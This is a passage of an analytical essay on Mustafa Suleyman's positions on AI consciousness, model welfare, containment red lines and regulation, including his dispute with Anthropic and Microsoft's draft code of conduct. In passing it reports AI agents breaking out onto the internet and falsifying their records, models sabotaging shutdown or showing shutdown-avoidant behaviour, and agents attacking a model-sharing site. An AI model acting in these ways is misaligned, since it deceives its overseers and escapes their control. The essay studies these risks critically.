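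Biological naturalism gives Suleyman a respectable reason to doubt that today's models are conscious, but not enough to be certain they aren't. He has emphasized the idea that consciousness evolved to help organisms survive. That may explain why animals are conscious, but it doesn't show that nothing else could be, just as the evolution of wings doesn't show that only living things can fly.

### The dispute with Anthropic

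Anthropic hired its first full-time AI welfare researcher in 2024. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from the model and which it uses in training. The company wrote that it was "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", a being whose interests count morally, but that "the issue is live enough to warrant caution". Anthropic did not say that Claude was conscious.

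Anthropic has acted on that uncertainty. It gave some Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users in rare, extreme cases, and in October 2026 it banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. It also promised to preserve the weights (a model's learned numbers) of every model it had released publicly, and to interview models before retiring them. Part of its reason was safety. According to *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, Anthropic cited "shutdown-avoidant behaviors" in advanced models in its policy.

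Suleyman told Decoder in June 2026 that speculating about Claude's consciousness was a "philosophical failing", The Verge reported in *Mustafa Suleyman, CEO of Microsoft AI, said it’s “really, really dangerous*. That September, he made a fuller case in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026). Besides the biological argument, he objected that Anthropic encouraged Claude to imitate human traits. He also argued that Anthropic's reasoning was circular, because it trains Claude on a text about Claude's possible moral status, Claude repeats those ideas fluently in the first person, and people then take its words as signs of an inner life. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* that he called this "an epistemic hall of mirrors".

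He is right that Claude's statements about itself are poor evidence, but Anthropic wrote in the same constitution that it does not treat Claude's reports about its consciousness as evidence of consciousness, because training shapes them. His objection therefore applies more to users who believe those reports than to Anthropic's stated reasons for caution. It also applies to his own policy, because if Microsoft trains an AI never to claim feelings, the absence of such claims will be no better evidence than Claude's statements of uncertainty.

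His larger worry was that people would lose control of a model trained to think it might have rights, because it would resist those who seemed to violate them. He particularly objected to Anthropic wanting Claude to feel free to refuse its instructions as a "conscientious objector". As a warning, he described an incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, told only to maximise a benchmark score, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and falsified their records. "Imagine if they also believed they had feelings and rights that were being infringed," he wrote.

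But the agents in his example had not needed that belief. The incident also counts against his August 2025 essay, which called it "simplistic anthropomorphism" to fear that deception could emerge without anyone designing it. 新浪网's *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, noted that he cited no controlled experiment showing that welfare language in training makes models harder to control. He did cite tests in which some models sabotaged their own shutdown, but those tests were not designed to check whether welfare language was the cause. Researchers could test his claim by training otherwise identical models with and without such language and comparing how often they resist instructions. Until someone does, the risk is plausible but its size is unknown. The need for Anthropic's precautions is also uncertain, since nobody knows whether there is any welfare to protect.

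Microsoft's commercial interests in the dispute are mixed. It has invested in Anthropic, but Suleyman had said in June that he wanted to "eliminate" what Microsoft pays for Anthropic's models. He praised Anthropic's commitment to safety and said he did not want a fight between companies. He answered "No. Not while I'm around" when asked on the Forward Future podcast whether Microsoft would ever protect its models' feelings in the same way.

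### "They're not and they can't be"

Suleyman made his strongest statement on consciousness in the AfroTech interview, where he told CNBC that it would be "absurd" to research whether models are conscious "because they're not and they can't be". He did not say that anyone should stop others from doing such research, and he acknowledged that "different organizations have different missions".

A year later he sounded less certain. His September 2026 essay had opened with the words "AIs are not conscious", and many readers took him to mean that they never could be. On 1 November he posted a clarification on X. *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he said he had not meant that "AIs cannot be conscious" and would change his position if evidence emerged. He called developing conscious AI "reckless". If signs of consciousness appeared during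 training, he wanted everyone to pause AI development until researchers could design them out. He also wanted any evidence made public immediately, because the other eight billion people on Earth had not agreed to the experiment.

The clarification concerned his essay, not the CNBC interview, so he has not formally withdrawn "can't be". The two statements are consistent if "they" meant only the models of 2025, but then his remark about research makes little sense. If later models might be conscious, developing ways to find out is sensible, and his proposed pause would depend on them. By September 2026 he had softened on this point. According to 新浪网, he accepted research into models' inner experience as long as developers kept it separate from training and open to outside review.

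His use of the word "species" also changed. In his 2024 talk, "digital species" was a friendly metaphor for companions. In September 2026 he warned the BBC of a "silicon species" that might compete with humans (Hunt, 2026, *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species*). According to Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026), his warning applied if people gave AI its own objectives and resources. In the November post he argued that developers had no right to create a new conscious species.

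On 7 December 2026, five weeks after the clarification, Suleyman offered "can it suffer?" as a working definition of consciousness and said that suffering requires "a biologically instantiated pain network". Fortune's Jeremy Kahn mentioned research that had found internal patterns in models that work somewhat like pain. Suleyman dismissed it because the pattern had no "manifestation" in biology, Lichtenberg reported. He had already dismissed a model's statements as a product of training and its behaviour as imitation. Under his biological requirement, no AI running on ordinary chips could count as conscious, whatever researchers found inside it.

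## What were his red lines, and had they moved since 2023?

Suleyman named almost the same dangerous capabilities in 2023 and in 2025, but his response to them changed. In 2023 he ran a company that avoided building them, and he wanted governments to mandate several safety rules. By December 2025 he was building superintelligence at Microsoft and no longer asked for particular laws. He promised to stop if he couldn't show that a system would stay under control, but he did not say how Microsoft would decide when to stop.

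### Why containment was hard

*The Coming Wave* is largely about containment, meaning the ability to limit, monitor and if necessary stop a technology. In a 2023 interview about the book, Suleyman told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the main threat was "the proliferation of power". He said that if companies kept publishing each new generation of frontier models for anyone to download, small groups and perhaps individuals would gain powers that only states had held. He thought concentrated power was just as bad, because it could lead to authoritarian rule.

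Suleyman saw strong incentives against containment, since governments wanted a strategic advantage and researchers wanted to work in the open. Capable models also kept getting smaller. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and three years later people were getting similar results from models with about 2 billion. Someone had compared restricting open models to stopping the rain by catching it in your hands. Suleyman called that "a very good rebuttal" but thought people had to discuss restrictions anyway. He had no objection to the open models of 2023, such as Meta's Llama 2. He also admitted a conflict of interest, since limits on open models would help a well-funded company like his.

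Wiblin pointed out that the book recommended "buying time, slowing down", while Inflection was planning a training run up to 100 times larger than GPT-4's. Suleyman replied that a run of that size was not dangerous in itself and that other companies would build such models whatever he did. He saw no reason to slow down yet and guessed that the danger of AI escaping control was about ten years away.

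He said autonomy and recursive self-improvement could bring that date forward. For him, autonomy included a model designing its own goals. In recursive self-improvement, a model updates its own code or retrains itself. Inflection worked on neither. When the time came to step back from these capabilities, he said, "then I will. And we should." He did not call for an immediate pause or a ban on self-improvement.

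### The rules he wanted in 2023

In July 2023 Inflection and six other companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Wiblin asked which commitments should become compulsory for all major labs, and Suleyman proposed three rules:

- Auditors should check the scale of each developer's latest model.
- A legal framework should cover harmful capabilities, so that models don't make it easier for non-specialists to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or bombs.
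- Nobody should use models for electioneering. A chatbot should not say whom it would vote for, or even explain the difference between two candidates.

Suleyman accepted that the election rule would have deprived voters of some useful information, saying that "you have to take benefits away in order to avoid harms". He left sharing security flaws off his list because he thought it was too complicated to legislate. Instead, he wanted it to be customary to tell companies about flaws confidentially, about 60 days before anyone made them public.

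He and the political scientist Ian Bremmer proposed three regimes for international AI governance in Foreign Affairs that year, modelled on climate science, financial stability and arms control. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews research so that governments can argue about policy from a shared account of the facts. The Financial Stability Board looks for risks that could spread through the world's financial system. Arms control treaties limit weapons and often let countries check on one another. Only the treaties can bind a government, since the panel and the board work by informing and coordinating.

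Suleyman had already seen outside oversight fail. He told Wiblin that DeepMind's founders had made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale to Google. Google later set up an ethics council with nine independent members. The members could not block a technology and saw only what the company showed them, but Suleyman considered the council a first step. It fell apart within a week, after a campaign against one member over her remarks about gay and transgender people. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then dropped a plan to turn DeepMind into a separate company with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected.

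Asked what labs could realistically do next, he said, "I'm really stuck." He said academics could audit models, but many would later take what they had learned to a competing commercial lab. He preferred professional security testers, who have a business reason to keep secrets but could still say publicly whether a company met a standard.

### Humanist superintelligence

On 6 November 2025, shortly after the new OpenAI agreement, Suleyman published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He used "humanist superintelligence" to mean very capable AI that would stay under human control and serve human interests. He distinguished containing a system (securing and controlling it) from aligning it (making it "care" enough about people not to harm them). He put containment first and asked how anyone would contain a superintelligence, "let alone" align it.

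He argued that both jobs would be permanent, because a system that kept improving could outgrow its earlier safeguards. Every laboratory, start-up and government would also have to do them, and he had met nobody with a reassuring answer about how that would happen.

His partial solution was to build systems that focused on particular problems and had "real restrictions on autonomy". His example was MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, which solved 85% of the difficult cases published in a leading medical journal, while doctors solved about 20% at best. The example supports his case because a system that only diagnoses disease has few opportunities to escape human control.

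But he also listed an AI companion for everyone as a use of humanist superintelligence, and a companion that teaches, organises and comforts its user is a very general product. If Microsoft uses its new freedom to work on methods that might outperform people at all tasks, it can't rely mainly on narrowness for safety.

The largest change since 2023 was in Suleyman's goal. That year he told Wiblin that Inflection was "not trying to build a superintelligence" and that the obsession with the subject had distracted policymakers from misuse. His complaint was mostly about tactics, since he also said ten times as many people should be working on misalignment.

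### The red lines

In a December 2025 Bloomberg interview, Suleyman told Mishal Husain that Microsoft would not keep developing "a system that has the potential to run away from us" until it could prove the system would remain safe. He described containment and alignment as "necessary prerequisites" and "red lines", and thought everyone in the industry should accept them.

Suleyman said three capabilities raise the risk: setting its own goals, improving its own code and acting autonomously. He saw no sign that existing systems were improving themselves or operating autonomously. He wanted developers to be more cautious and transparent as such abilities emerged. He also wanted more audits, more government involvement and "proactive declarations" of how close each developer was to them.

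This was his 2023 list, with goal-setting counted separately. He had avoided these capabilities at Inflection, but at Microsoft he proposed to approach them carefully. Microsoft was already testing Copilot Actions, and a company that sells agents could hardly rule out autonomy altogether.

How much the red lines restrict Microsoft depends on which of his statements one uses.

| Statement | What it restricts | Condition |
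|---|---|---|
| November essay | The design of the AI | It stays within limits on its field and autonomy |
| Bloomberg, on systems that could "run away" | Further development | Microsoft can prove the system will remain safe |
| Bloomberg, on releasing a superintelligence | Release | Microsoft is confident that people can control it |

Husain asked Suleyman whether he would hold back a superintelligence until he was "confident" that people could control it. "Yeah, I think that's right," Suleyman said. A limit on release is much weaker than a limit on development, because a system able to escape could do so during testing.

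Proof is a very demanding standard, because developers can test a model in thousands of situations without proving that it will behave well in every other one. The problem is harder for the kind of system Suleyman's essay discusses, which keeps changing and would need a new proof each time. If he meant the word literally, Microsoft might have to stop work on any system with the potential to escape, though the promise is much easier to keep if he meant that a model must pass Microsoft's own tests.

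Developers also can't always tell whether a system could escape until they have built some of it. Suleyman told Wiblin in 2023 that people in the labs believed they could make progress on safety only by building the technology. His line therefore has to fall somewhere during development, and he did not say where.

He also did not say who would judge, though he raised the question in the essay: "And who makes that assessment?" His talk of audits suggests a role for outsiders, but he did not say they could stop a project. That would leave Microsoft deciding about its own product under commercial pressure. He acknowledged in the essay that developers of less safe systems might move faster, which he called a collective action problem. He also told Husain that the industry was taking "a huge bet" on its data centres and had to deliver in the next few years.

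Still, Suleyman's wording sensibly puts the burden of proof on Microsoft. He had said that the company must show that a dangerous system is safe before continuing, so doubt alone would be enough reason to stop. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) instead described a pledge to halt work that posed a threat to people, which would allow Microsoft to continue until somebody found a threat.

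He called this "a novel position in the industry", though Anthropic had already committed in a 2023 policy to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities.

In his September 2025 interview with Wired, Suleyman accepted superintelligence if its makers could contain and align it. He set the same condition in December, so he was not retreating from an earlier opposition. Wired's summary line had him calling AI that exceeds human intelligence dangerous, but his printed answer was more permissive.

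### Husain's two challenges

Husain asked how far anyone could trust such promises, given Microsoft's record. The company had disabled some services used by the Israeli defence ministry after The Guardian reported evidence of mass surveillance of Palestinians. Suleyman praised the reporting and said Microsoft had made all the necessary changes "as soon as we became aware of it".

That answer seems generous to Microsoft, given the dates. In May 2025 the company said it had no evidence of its products harming people or of the ministry breaking its terms. The Guardian published its findings in early August, and Microsoft cut off the services in late September. Suleyman may have been counting from when the company confirmed the breach. But journalists had found what Microsoft's checks had missed, and a complaint in Ireland alleged that Microsoft's data centres still hosted applications used to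 monitor Palestinians.

Suleyman agreed with Husain that it was hard to have confidence in such controls. He said the most Microsoft could do was audit its systems and remove customers who broke the rules as quickly as possible. The case shows the weakness of acting only after finding a problem. Removing a customer at that point can work, but it may be too late to stop an AI system that has already escaped. The case doesn't show that Microsoft would miss a dangerous model, because an AI developer sees more of its own model than a cloud company sees of what its customers do.

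Husain also told him that he sounded "much more sanguine" than in 2023, when he had proposed the three international regimes, and asked whether his job was the reason. "No, I'm still calling for those things," he replied. He wanted a financial stability board for AI, a process like the one for climate, and an equivalent of ICAN to audit progress. ICAN, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, is a disarmament campaign and not an inspectorate, so he may have been thinking of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

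He explained that such institutions take so long to build that work on them had to start immediately, even though the harms were still distant. This position is coherent, and he had not demanded an emergency response in 2023 either. But by his own estimates the danger had come closer. In 2023 he had put it about ten years away, and in December 2025 he expected the risky capabilities in five years, or maybe ten.

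His tone had also changed on open models. Asked about AI's concentration in two countries, he told Husain that open source was "doing very well" and that the cost of a question to a top model had fallen 90% in two years. "When the cost goes down, everybody gets access," he said. In 2023 he had feared such wide access to future models. He had expected models 1,000 times larger within three years, which meant the generation that worried him was due in 2026.

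### Did he want regulation?

Suleyman told Wired in September 2025, "I'm not calling for regulation." Three months later he told Bloomberg that "regulation is necessary", and that saying so was controversial in Silicon Valley.

Suleyman's remark to Wired concerned a single product design question, AI that seems conscious. He had not ruled out legislation even on that question, since his August essay allowed for the possibility of compulsory reminders to users. To Bloomberg he defended regulation in general, saying that cars work only because of driver training, emissions rules, streetlights and speed limits, and that "we just need more of that".

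Suleyman favoured regulating AI in principle and over the long term, but he opposed rushing it and did not think AI needed "emergency regulation" yet. He welcomed the European Union's moves to scale back parts of its AI Act, which he saw as a regulator listening to feedback. After a trip to China, he was also impressed by how thoughtful some of its regulation was.

He therefore asked for less than he had in 2023. He still wanted audits, but he did not tell Husain that the law should require them, and his rules on weapons and elections did not come up. He cited the White House commitments, which he had once wanted to make partly compulsory, as proof that he supported governance. After moving to Microsoft, he seems to have held on to his belief in regulation more than to his specific demands.

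### The draft code of conduct

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models and opened a public consultation. Microsoft intended the code to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026). Microsoft wrote in the draft that containing, controlling and aligning superintelligence was "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced" (quoted in *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft*, MediaPost, 2026).

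*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) lists the main rules in the company's draft code. Human control ranks above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

These rules turn part of the November essay into instructions. An agent that gives up when it lacks permission is safer than one that looks for another way in, even if it is less useful. But a rule about shutdown works only if training makes the model obey it, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The rules also apply to models, whereas Suleyman's promise to Bloomberg was about Microsoft. Even if a model followed the code in every test, that would not prove it would remain safe.

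### Calls to slow down

Microsoft released the draft during a public argument about the pace of AI. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan to slow development. Holmes, in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?*, wrote that Microsoft's leaders were among those who then made similar calls.

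Suleyman's own request was more limited. In *Microsoft AI chief*, Herrera (2026) reported that he said it was time for the labs to coordinate, which meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". He would not say whether Microsoft was joining a safety pact. He called an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity "not really a helpful frame".

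He did acknowledge that models had advanced quickly, telling Herrera that they could now write flawless code and breach systems. He referred to an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nine months earlier, he had seen no indication of systems operating autonomously. If the attack counts as autonomous action, one of his three risky capabilities had arrived years before he expected it. His call for disclosure was consistent with what he had proposed doing in that case, though telling selected third parties is less open than the "proactive declarations" he had described to Husain.

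On 17 September he made his third appearance on Decoder. Patel wanted to discuss which AI dangers were real, whether alignment was adequate as an idea, and whether the industry needed to slow down. The Verge titled the episode *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real and Anthropic is making it worse*. Suleyman had published his essay against Anthropic's training of Claude that week, so he was objecting to how a competitor built its models as well as to the speed of the whole industry.

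Amodei's plan included permanent, employee-level access for independent evaluators. Suleyman told Fortune that labs had discussed such evaluators for years but still had to find a neutral third party, define the work, set a starting date and settle details with regulators. In 2023, he had been stuck on finding the third party. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now had employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them.
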